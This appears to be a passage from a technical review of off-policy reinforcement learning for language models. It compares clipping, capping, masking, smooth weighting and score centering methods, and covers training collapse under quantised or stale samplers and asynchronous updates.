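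LGPO also avoided the collapse seen with GRPO on Countdown with one update per batch, where the clip never acts. Adding a weak KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and GRPO's reward fell to zero around step 900. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters also deteriorated late in training. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of any limit on the updates.

Numerical discrepancy may also have contributed, since their GRPO ratio excludes it. The dense model that Zhong and colleagues trained with VeXact was much more stable without the discrepancy, even though nothing limited its updates.

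### A collapse after removing the weight

Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems, with an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer. They isolated the numerical discrepancy between the two by making one update per batch, which left no policy lag for the token weight to correct. They capped the weight at 5. The weighted policy gradient was the most stable method and performed best on 90 competition problems. Without the weight, training quickly collapsed and the policy's next-token choices became far less varied. Making the trainer reuse the sampler's experts reduced the discrepancy but did not prevent the collapse.

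Zheng and colleagues explain that the unweighted objective is no longer a first-order approximation to the true one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing each response's gradient by its length also breaks the approximation, yet that version stayed stable and performed only somewhat worse.

A more specific explanation is that the numerical discrepancy persists, affecting every batch from the first update onward, while policy lag disappears each time the sampler receives new weights. The uncorrected models of Yu and colleagues did not collapse, but responses here could be far longer, and the 8-bit sampler made the discrepancy larger. The unweighted runs on Countdown do not contradict the collapse, because neither the weighted nor the unweighted version corrected the numerical discrepancy.

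The token weight was not enough to keep training stable once policy lag entered. When Zheng and colleagues made two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if they kept the weight but removed either the clip or routing replay. Reusing the experts that the trainer had chosen under the old parameters worked best with two updates, while reusing the sampler's experts worked better with four or eight. They suggest that forcing the trainer to use the sampler's experts biases even the first update, and that this bias is worth accepting only when the data are older.

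## Capping, masking and centring the update

A token's ratio can fall above or below PPO's allowed interval, with a positive or negative advantage. The clip removes the gradient in only two of these four cases. Several newer methods limit large weights more evenly. Score centering instead corrects the average update without using a ratio.

### PPO's clip, case by case

For each token, PPO takes the smaller of $rA$ and the same product with $r$ clipped. When the clipped product is smaller, the token has no gradient. Otherwise the gradient is $rA\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so the token's weight is $r$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the weights are:

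| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $r$ | $r$ | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | $r$ | $r$, without limit |

The zeros occur where the policy has already moved in the direction that the advantage favours. PPO keeps the gradient where the policy has moved the wrong way, so that training can undo the move. A token from a correct answer therefore never has a weight above 1.2, but a token from a wrong answer can have a weight of 40. A weight that large requires a denominator of at most 1/40, for example an old probability of 0.001 with a new one of 0.04. A few small updates rarely produce such a ratio, but numerical discrepancy can if the denominator is the sampler's probability.

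The *dual clip* closes this gap. For negative advantages it maximises

$$\max\big( \min( r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A ),\ cA \big), \qquad c > 1.$$

Once $r$ exceeds $c$, the objective stays at $cA$ and the gradient is zero. The training library verl sets $c$ to 3 by default, according to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026), so the weight rises with $r$ up to 3 and then drops to zero. The drawback is that training on a wrong answer can no longer lower a token's probability once it has genuinely more than tripled.

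Clipping by sign also moves tokens whose average advantage is zero. If a token has a ratio of 1.5 and its advantage is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the average update should be zero. But PPO drops the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, which pushes the token down with an average weight of 0.75. When the ratio is below the clipping interval, PPO keeps only the positive updates and pushes the token up. Both effects pull outlying tokens back towards the model in the denominator, which helps if that model is the old policy, but helps less if it is a sampler with a systematic error.

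A clipped token still counts in the average loss, but the reward for its response no longer directly affects its probability. Clipping restricts unlikely tokens the most. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but a token at 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012. If the less likely token rose exactly to its limit in every batch, it would take 22 batches to pass 0.5.

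### Capping the weight

*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) keeps every token's gradient and limits only the multiplier. If $k$ is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's, the update is

$$\min(k, C)\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t).$$

The software treats the capped weight as a fixed number and differentiates only the log-probability. In PPO, the gradient comes from the ratio, so holding the ratio constant would remove the gradient. CISPO, the method used for MiniMax-M1, also caps token ratios and uses them as fixed weights. In their experiments, Marek and Ryabinin represent both TIS and CISPO with a token cap of 2 and leave out CISPO's other components.

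The cap can also apply to the sequence ratio $W$, giving every token in the response the weight $\min(W, C)$. This is equivalent to sampling from a distribution proportional to $\min(\pi_\theta, C\mu)$, as Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO*. On long responses, a sequence cap removes most of the gradient. In the lognormal model with $s = 0.05$, a cap of 2 lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.97 at 100 tokens, 0.58 at 1,000 and 0.02 at 10,000. Token caps matter only when the token ratios have heavy tails. In the same lognormal model, a token cap of 2 would almost never take effect, because a single log-ratio would have to be about 14 standard deviations from zero.

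### Masking tokens and responses

IcePop, which the Ling Team introduced in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), drops outlying tokens instead of capping them:

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \leq k \leq 5, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ compares the trainer's old policy with the sampler, so it measures only numerical discrepancy. PPO's clip handles the policy lag separately. The Ling Team argue that capped outliers still disturb each update slightly, and that these disturbances accumulate. In their test, the mask removed one or two tokens per thousand. The removed tokens came disproportionately from positions where the model was uncertain, so some may have marked real choices in the reasoning.

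KPop, which Guo, Sun and colleagues published as a blog post in May 2026, uses a different measure of disagreement. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, describe it as a threshold on the binary KL divergence in both directions. For a sampler probability $q$ and a trainer probability $p$, one direction is

$$d(q \,\|\, p) = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

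This measure penalises changes that move a lot of probability. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 10 but a divergence of only 0.007 nats, or 0.014 with the arguments swapped. A token that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a ratio of 2 and a divergence of 0.18 nats, or 0.19 swapped. IcePop's interval would drop the first token and keep the second, while a KL threshold of 0.1 would keep the first and drop the second.

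Masking can also remove whole responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a response only if

$$\max_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \mu(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t) \big) \leq \delta.$$

The divergence covers the full vocabulary, so it does not depend on which token the sampler drew. Calculating it needs no extra pass through the model but does require the sampler's full distribution at every position. Marek and Ryabinin estimate that these distributions would take up about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each.

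The threshold is the same for all lengths, but longer responses have more positions that could exceed it. If one position in 100,000 exceeds it, the rule rejects about 1 per cent of 1,000-token responses and 10 per cent of 10,000-token ones. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests adding a limit on the average divergence, which allows both thresholds to be looser.

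### Five ratios under each rule

Suppose that five tokens are possible at some prefix, with ratios from 0.5 to 40:

| Ratio $k$ (exact weight) | Sampler's probability | Policy's probability | No correction | Cap at 2 | Mask outside 0.5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.0965 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.4500 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.285 | 0.3135 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0600 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
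| 40 | 0.002 | 0.0800 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average squared weight | | | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

With exact weights, the average squared weight is 4.18, and more than three quarters of it comes from a token that the sampler picks once in 500 draws. All three alternatives remove this source of variance.

Capping and masking also bias the gradient towards the sampler's choices. Without a correction, the token with ratio 0.5 has twice its proper influence and the token with ratio 40 has a fortieth. The cap gives the token with ratio 40 a twentieth of its proper influence, and the mask gives it none. The policy is then too slow to learn good solutions that start with this token and too slow to abandon bad ones.

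### A smooth weight for whole responses

Shen and colleagues replace the hard sequence cap with a smooth function. Any weight $\phi(W)$ makes the sampler's responses represent a distribution $Q$ proportional to $\mu\,\phi(W)$. They choose $Q$ to stay near the sampler, favour responses that the policy prefers and keep the average ratio below a limit:

$$\min_Q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \mu) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_Q[\log W] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[W] \leq C.$$

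Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log Q = \log \mu + \alpha \log W - \lambda W + \text{constant}$, where $\lambda$ enforces the limit. After rescaling so that $\phi(1) = 1$, the weight is

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1-W)}, \qquad c_1 = \alpha,\; c_2 = \lambda.$$

Their method, VESPO, uses $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$ for positive advantages, and $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 2$ for negative ones:

| Sequence ratio | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 | 40 |
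|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, positive advantage | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Weight, negative advantage | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Like PPO, VESPO gives little weight to good answers that have already become more likely and reduces the weight of bad answers that have become less likely. Unlike PPO, it also limits the weight of bad answers with large ratios. No VESPO weight exceeds 1.24.

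The derivation explains the function's shape better than its parameter values. With $\lambda = 0$, $\alpha = 0$ gives no correction and $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact weight. The exponents of 2 and 3 lie outside this range, and the derivation does not require different values for positive and negative advantages. Shen and colleagues chose the values by experiment. Using the positive-advantage values for both signs made training unstable, while using the negative-advantage values for both slowed it. They conclude that it is important to weaken the penalty on bad answers that the policy already avoids. A response mask could have a similar effect by dropping only those answers.

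On long responses, VESPO acts as a soft mask. In the lognormal model at 10,000 tokens, the median sequence ratio is about 0.000004, which gives a weight below one in a billion. At that length, only responses whose total log-ratio stays near zero affect the update.

### Limits that depend on entropy

A fixed interval treats a given ratio alike at every position, although ratios naturally vary more where the model is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues use the entropy $H_t$ of the sampler's next-token distribution to set the limit. If an update changes the logits by amounts that differ by at most $R$, they prove that the token's log-ratio $\delta_t$ satisfies

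$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta_t^2] \leq R\,(e^R - 1)\, H_t.$$

Their Entropy-Normalized Trust Region (ENTR) accordingly keeps a token only if

$$|\delta_t| \leq \sqrt{\tau (H_t + 10^{-8})},$$

with $\tau$ set to 1.0 or 1.6, and applies PPO's clip to the tokens that remain. With $\tau = 1.6$, the rule allows ratios from about 0.14 to 7.4 at an entropy of 2.5 nats, but only from 0.88 to 1.13 at 0.01 nats.

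The bound describes the average over tokens, so an unlikely token at a confident position can exceed it even when nothing unusual has happened. Suppose the sampler gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001. The entropy is 0.008 nats, and ENTR drops any token whose ratio differs from one by more than about 12 per cent. If the trainer's logit for the unlikely token is 0.3 higher, the token's ratio is 1.35 and ENTR drops it. The confidence-dependent cap of Yu and colleagues would not affect this token, because it allows ratios up to about 3.3 there.

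The two rules therefore treat surprising tokens at confident positions in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues regard large deviations at these positions as noise from the sampler's arithmetic. But if such a token begins correcting a mistake, masking it also removes a useful update.

### Why a small mismatch causes drift

Caps and masks limit variance but do not remove a bias that Marek and Ryabinin call *drift*. A token's *score* is the gradient of its log-probability. As with reward baselines, the average score at any prefix is zero if the policy chooses the token, because the policy's probabilities $p_v$ sum to one. If the sampler chooses token $v$ with probability $q_v$, the average score is $\bar{s} = \sum_v q_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v$, which is generally not zero. Its component for the logit of token $v$ is $q_v - p_v$, so it moves the policy towards the sampler.

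The expected update at a prefix then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\, s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\, \bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. If every answer earns +1, there is nothing to learn, yet the drift still changes the policy. For the five tokens above, the average change to each logit would be in proportion to these numbers:

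| Ratio | No correction | Cap at 2 | Mask | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.097 | +0.009 | +0.008 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.050 | +0.043 | +0.036 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.029 | +0.030 | +0.025 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.040 | −0.014 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.078 | −0.068 | −0.074 | 0 |

The cap and the mask correct the more ordinary ratios but leave most of the drift on the token with ratio 40.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this does not solve the problem, because the average advantage is zero for the prompt but not for each prefix. Suppose half of all answers are correct, but 90 per cent are correct after a good first step. The average of reward minus baseline is then +0.4 after that step, and drift pulls the policy towards the sampler there. After a bad first step with a success rate of 10 per cent, the average is −0.4 and drift pushes the policy away.

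Drift can accumulate in online training because the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's new weights. Suppose quantisation adds 0.1 to one token's logit in the sampler. With a fixed sampler and constant positive rewards, drift stops once the trainer's logit has risen by 0.1. In online training, however, quantisation adds another 0.1 to the raised logit when the sampler is updated, so the trainer's logit can keep rising. Even the nearly constant discrepancy that Li and colleagues measured could therefore shift the policy a long way over hundreds of updates.

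Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown with a slightly perturbed sampler. When the sampler followed the trainer, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-centred rewards. This fits the theory, since drift grows with the average reward. With a fixed sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. Marek and Ryabinin attribute the other failures to a separate problem, in which negative rewards can push the log-probability of old answers down without limit.

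### Subtracting the expected score

*Score centering* replaces the sampled token's score $s$ with $s - \bar{s}$. The average of the new score under the sampler is zero, so the drift disappears and the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,(s - \bar{s})] = \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s).$$

Exact importance weights also remove drift, but they use a multiplier that depends on the sampled token. In the five-token example, this multiplier is usually near one but occasionally 40. The expected score depends only on the prefix, so sampling a rare token doesn't change it.

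Calculating $\bar{s}$ exactly would require the sampler's full distribution at every position. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens, a set $H$, and fill in the rest with the trainer's distribution, scaled to the right total. Because the trainer's own scores average zero, the sum over the remaining tokens reduces to one over $H$:

$$\bar{s} \approx \sum_{v \in H} (q_v - \rho\, p_v)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_v,$$

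where $\rho$ is the sampler's total probability outside $H$ divided by the trainer's.

In their tests, storing 128 or even 32 tokens worked as well as storing the full distribution, and training with 128 took at most 1 per cent longer than with the other methods.

Some bias remains because the covariance still uses the sampler's probabilities. Suppose the token with ratio 40 always earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0. The correct update to its logit is $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.074$, but score centering gives $0.002 \times 0.998 = 0.002$. Score centering removes the spurious drift, but the policy still learns very slowly from tokens that the sampler rarely picks. In the earlier example of three answers with a fixed sampler, the baseline already equals the average reward, so score centering changes nothing and the policy still converges to the second-best answer.

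Combining the two methods reduces this bias. If $w$ is a capped or masked weight, the combined update is

$$R\,\big( w s - \mathbb{E}_q[w s] \big).$$

The weight moves the covariance closer to the policy's own distribution, and the subtraction removes the drift that capping or masking leaves behind.

### Quantised and stale samplers

Marek and Ryabinin compared the corrections on the same basic policy gradient, with one update per batch. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with samplers of decreasing precision, including the cache in which the model stores its calculations for earlier tokens. The figures are accuracy on the training problems:

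| Sampler | Score centering | TIS, cap of 2 | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Stable | Stable | No correction reaches 58% |
| 4-bit floating-point cache | 52% (5 runs) | 51% (4 runs) | No correction collapses within 200 steps; masking collapses late |
| 8-bit integer model, 4-bit integer cache | 30% (4 runs) | 12% (3 runs) | All below 5% |

The one-point difference in the middle row is too small to show which method is better. The 18-point difference in the last row comes from several runs, but even score centering reached only about half the accuracy possible with a better sampler.

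Experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown used three runs per method. With an 8-bit integer sampler, score centering performed best, whether alone or combined with a cap or mask. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 updates, the combined versions performed best. This is expected because a quantised sampler stays close to the trainer, whereas a stale one can differ enough from the trainer for the remaining bias to matter.

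PPO collapsed with the quantised sampler but not with the stale one. Marek and Ryabinin explain that PPO's clip suits ratios that come from policy movement, not from numerical error. The clip may also have contributed by pulling the policy towards the ratio's denominator, which in these tests was the quantised sampler.

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately used severe mismatches and limited responses to 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one. These conditions were a substitute for long training with a milder mismatch, which they lacked the resources to repeat many times. The competing methods also kept their default settings. The results strongly support removing drift when quantisation is severe, but score centering has no demonstrated advantage with an ordinary 8-bit sampler.

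### How the other methods compare

Most comparisons between caps, masks and smooth weights report one result per method, without the spread over repeated training runs:

| Study | Model | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Every Step Evolves* | Ring-mini-2.0 | AIME 2025 | IcePop about 6% above TIS, in relative terms |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Four mathematics benchmarks | VESPO 70.0, BAPO 63.6, GSPO 59.1, GRPO 57.0, CISPO 48.7 |
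| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus, a web research task | ENTR 37.3, KPop 34.9, M2PO 33.7, IcePop 32.5, GRPO 28.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 to 2026 | ENTR 17.0, M2PO 16.3, KPop 16.2, IcePop 15.8, GRPO 13.6 |

BAPO adjusts PPO's clip limits during training, and M2PO masks the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until their average falls below a limit.

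In the IcePop test, training without a correction collapsed after about 200 steps, while IcePop and TIS both remained stable for 600. Their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by one or two of the 30 problems, which is too little to tell from a single run which is better. Narrowing the mask had a clearer effect, as lowering its upper limit from 5 to 2 immediately destabilised training. This suggests that tokens with moderately large ratios are worth keeping.

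VESPO's lead on the 30-billion-parameter model is harder to attribute to chance. With eight updates per batch, VESPO finished 6.4 points ahead of BAPO, its closest competitor. With 64, it still scored 61.8, compared with 48.6 for GRPO. But Shen and colleagues selected each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores. GRPO averaged 54.0, 57.0, 51.1 and 52.4 with 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates, respectively, so differences of a few points may be noise, including VESPO's 1.5-point lead on a Llama model and its 1.2-point lead on programming. On Qwen3-8B-Base, VESPO tied with SAPO, which replaces PPO's clip with a smooth token weight.

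The AIME results of Zhao and colleagues do not reliably distinguish the four masking methods. Each score comes from 90 problems with four answers each, so its standard error is about two points even if all 360 answers are independent. ENTR's 2.4-point lead over KPop on BrowseComp-Plus is suggestive, but that comparison was also not repeated across runs. The 6.9 per cent in the abstract is this difference in relative terms.

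Zhao and colleagues found a much larger gap in their test on grade-school mathematics with tools. They set every mask to remove 0.07 per cent of tokens in the first batch. By the end, IcePop was removing 19 per cent of tokens and had 65 per cent accuracy, while KPop was removing 17 per cent and had 71 per cent accuracy. ENTR removed 0.12 per cent and reached 95.7 per cent accuracy, and M2PO removed 0.24 per cent and reached 94.4 per cent. It is unclear whether heavy masking caused the poor results, since a failing policy also produces more extreme ratios. The test was also unfavourable to IcePop because its mask originally applied only to numerical discrepancy, but here it also covered policy lag, with data up to 18 updates old.

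The studies disagree on whether to cap or mask. IcePop did better than TIS on Ring-mini-2.0, and Yu and colleagues found it the strongest competitor on two of their three models. With the 4-bit cache, Marek and Ryabinin found that masking collapsed while capping stayed stable, but they left out the PPO clip that normally accompanies IcePop. Capping can also be unstable. CISPO collapsed after about 280 steps in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where the data were up to seven updates old and responses could be about 16 times as long.

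## Stale samples, falling effective sample size and training collapse

Developers could avoid policy lag by sending the sampler new weights after every update and training only on responses from the current policy, but they accept some lag because waiting for those responses leaves expensive processors idle. If the lag grows too large, training can collapse, and researchers disagree about why. The effective sample size usually falls first, which suggests that variance is the cause, but some experiments show that bias alone can cause a collapse.

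### What old responses buy

The simplest way to save time is to make several updates from each batch. *Asynchronous training* goes further by running the sampler and the trainer at the same time. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the longest response in the batch, and the sampler then waits for the trainer. The wait is longest for agents that run programs. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) notes that generating even a small batch of software engineering attempts can take more than 100 minutes.

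In the asynchronous system that Huang and colleagues use, the trainer takes finished responses from a queue while the sampler keeps writing. A limit $k$ sets how many updates the sampler's weights may lag behind the trainer's. New weights can also arrive in the middle of a response, so different parts of it may come from different versions of the policy. They compared this system, using their own method for stabilising it, with synchronous training:

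| Task | Limit $k$ | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, asynchronous | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 143 | 90 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 134 | 93 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 420 | 169 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

The last row shows a 2.5-fold speed-up, but only part of it comes from keeping the processors busy. Each step was about 1.8 times faster, and the asynchronous run also needed 220 steps instead of 300. The difference in steps may be partly chance, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. On the other two tasks, where both runs took 400 steps, the speed-ups were 1.6-fold and 1.4-fold. Huang and colleagues found no further gain in speed from limits above ten.

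### Smaller steps when the weights concentrate

When Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiments with $k = 10$, the effective sample size of the sequence weights fell before the KL divergence spiked and reward dropped. This happened even when they capped the sequence ratio at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than any other cap or mask they tried.

Their remedy, *variance controlled policy optimisation* (VCPO), keeps the cap and adds two changes. The first lowers the learning rate $\eta$ when a few responses dominate the batch:

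$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta \sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the effective sample fraction of the current batch, calculated from the uncapped ratios, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is its value at the start, when the policies still match. If the fraction falls to a quarter of its starting value, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the Adam optimiser that a batch four times as large permits twice the learning rate. The effective sample size never falls below one response, so with 512 responses and a starting fraction of one, the learning rate can fall by at most a factor of 23.

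The second change is a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. For response $i$ with weight $w_i$, reward $R_i$ and gradient of its log-probability $g_i$, the variance depends on the average of $w_i^2 (R_i - b)^2 \|g_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^\star = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 \|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2 \|g_i\|^2}.$$

Suppose a batch has one correct response with weight 8 and seven wrong ones with weight 1, and all the gradients are equally large. The ordinary baseline is the mean reward, 0.125, so the correct response has a coefficient of $8 \times 0.875 = 7$ in the update. The new baseline is 0.90, which reduces that coefficient to 0.79 and changes those of the wrong responses from −0.125 to −0.90. The sum of the squared coefficients falls from 49 to 6.3. However, the new baseline depends heavily on the correct response's reward,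 from which it is then subtracted, and this introduces some bias in small batches.

Huang and colleagues calculate and apply $b^\star$ in one pass by adding up $w_i R_i g_i$ and $w_i g_i$ separately and combining the sums at the end. This makes each step 19 per cent slower, whereas using one pass to measure the gradients and another to apply the baseline would make it about twice as slow.

On grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $k = 12$, VCPO matched synchronous training, while most of the alternatives collapsed. Using FP16 only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent it. These runs used GPUs known for large numerical discrepancies, so the failures were not due to lag alone. With the seven-billion-parameter model, VCPO stayed stable up to $k = 128$, the highest limit tested. Because $k$ is an upper limit on the lag, many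 of the responses may have been fresher.

### M2PO and responses 256 updates old

Zheng and colleagues instead enforced a minimum age, storing each response and training on it once, at least 256 updates later. Across six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, GRPO's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 10.6 points lower with these old responses than with fresh ones. Without the clip, training at first did much better than clipped GRPO, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed.

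They conclude that old responses remain informative and that clipping discards too much of this information. In 90 million tokens from one run, those with ratios further from one tended to come from positions with higher entropy, where the model's probability was spread more evenly over possible next tokens. *BAPO* (2025) also reports that as the data get older, GRPO clips more tokens, the policy's entropy falls faster and training becomes less stable.

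Their masking method, M2PO, drops the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until the average for the rest meets a limit:

$$\hat{M}_2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\log r_i)^2 \leq 0.04.$$

Squaring prevents log-ratios of +1 and −1 from cancelling, as they would in an ordinary average. The limit allows a typical log-ratio of about 0.2, but a few tokens can far exceed that if most of the others stay near zero.

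This limits the second moment of the logarithms of the importance weights, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a limit on the second moment of the weights themselves. To link the two, they prove that if every ratio lies between $1/R$ and $R$, the chi-square divergence is at most $R^2$ times the average squared log-ratio. If the largest ratio is 40, this guarantees only that the divergence is at most 64, so the bound does little to rule out heavy tails. Like PPO's clip, the rule also does not apply to tokens that come from wrong answers and have become more likely.

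M2PO trained on responses at least 256 updates old scored between 0.5 points below and 3.6 points above GRPO trained on fresh data. On the largest model, M2PO removed 0.06 per cent of tokens, while GRPO's clip removed 1.22 per cent on the same stale data. Each run's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, so it would not show a later decline, but the training curves for the largest model look stable.

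Other groups had less success with M2PO. Huang and colleagues used the recommended limit with $k = 12$, and M2PO sometimes masked nearly every token before training collapsed. They suggest that the mix of sample ages in their queue could widen the spread of ratios. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), which adjusts the weights to keep the effective sample size near a target, reports that a model trained with M2PO on responses 32 updates old improved and then declined. We therefore cannot tell how difficult data are to learn from by how many updates old they are.

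### Lag multiplied by the learning rate

Ten small updates may change a policy less than one large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between deliveries of new weights to the sampler. They trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without any extra correction. The table gives the number of updates before reward collapsed, which was the same for both models:

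| Updates between deliveries | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval between deliveries. Every run with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run with $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, so a long period of rising reward does not show that the settings are safe.

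The rows agree less closely than they appear to, because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only when the sampler received new weights. With an interval of 32, a recorded time of 32 means only that the first new version of the policy had already failed. Most settings also had only one run, although two more runs of the larger Llama model at the longest interval gave the same times.

If a developer follows the product rule and halves the learning rate when doubling the interval, training may need about twice as many updates, which could cancel the time that asynchronous training saves.

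The rule also conflicts with the M2PO experiments, which included the same three-billion-parameter Llama model. Extrapolated using the average lag, the rule implies that GRPO on responses at least 256 updates old would need a learning rate of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$, less than a hundredth of the $10^{-6}$ that Huang and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues report lower accuracy for GRPO on such data but no collapse. Unless their learning rate was extremely low, the boundary depends on other parts of the training setup.

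### How lag can feed on itself

Li and colleagues propose a mechanism by which lag can grow. They separate lag from the numerical discrepancy by having the trainer rescore each response with the sampler's old weights, which gives the middle probability needed to split the log-ratio exactly.

Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the trainer's weights after $k$ updates since the sampler last received a copy. If $g_k$ is the correct gradient and $b_k$ the bias that remains after a correction,

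$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + \eta (g_k + b_k), \qquad b_k \approx -M \Delta_k.$$

The matrix $M$ describes how the bias responds to the accumulated change. In a direction where $M$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, each update multiplies the existing change by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the change shrinks if $\lambda$ is positive and grows if it is negative. With $\eta\lambda = -0.1$, an initial change would grow about 45-fold in 40 updates.

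Score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average score, does not stop stale samples from repeatedly pushing the policy in the same direction. Suppose that a token leads to worse answers than its alternatives, and the policy has already made it less likely. The old sampler still draws the token at the original rate, so each update lowers its probability as though the policy had not changed. Weighting each update by the token's probability ratio would make these updates smaller, because the ratio falls with the token's probability under the current policy.

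In tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the bias of score centering grew in proportion to the size of $\Delta$. By step 40 it was 2.5 times the noise level, measured as the difference between two independent estimates of the correct gradient. The bias of capped token weights never exceeded the noise level. Under score centering, tokens with negative advantages also developed the larger lag, as the theory predicts. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) similarly attributes GRPO's failure on old data to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages.

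The theory is less successful at predicting the size of the bias. At step 20, its prediction for score centering was 136 times too large, though its direction partly agreed with that of the measured bias (cosine 0.55). Replacing the approximate weights with exact ones reduced the error in size to about a factor of four but lowered the cosine to 0.28. The experiments therefore support the existence of a feedback loop more strongly than they support this formula for it.

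### Different corrections for different sources

Li and colleagues then compared corrections on Countdown, using an 8-bit sampler with fresh weights, a 16-bit sampler that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, and one with both problems. They measured each model's KL divergence from a model trained without mismatch. A deviation of 1 equals the usual divergence between two such models from separate runs. The table gives deviation and test accuracy at step 40:

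| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7; 26.4% | 345; 0.2% | 107; 0.2% |
| PPO | 14.3; 26.2% | 699; 0.0% | — |
| Token weight, cap of 2 | 0.7; 43.2% | 4.5; 20.9% | 3.9; 27.1% |
| Score centering | 0.8; 46.5% | 31.7; 12.2% | 28.1; 18.4% |
| Capped weight with centering | 1.1; 46.0% | 2.1; 32.0% | 2.6; 30.5% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | — | 1.9; 31.7% | 2.2; 30.3% |

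Training without mismatch raised accuracy from 8.2 to 46.5 per cent. Score centering alone was enough for the 8-bit sampler, whose discrepancy stayed nearly constant, but a stale sampler also needed token weights.

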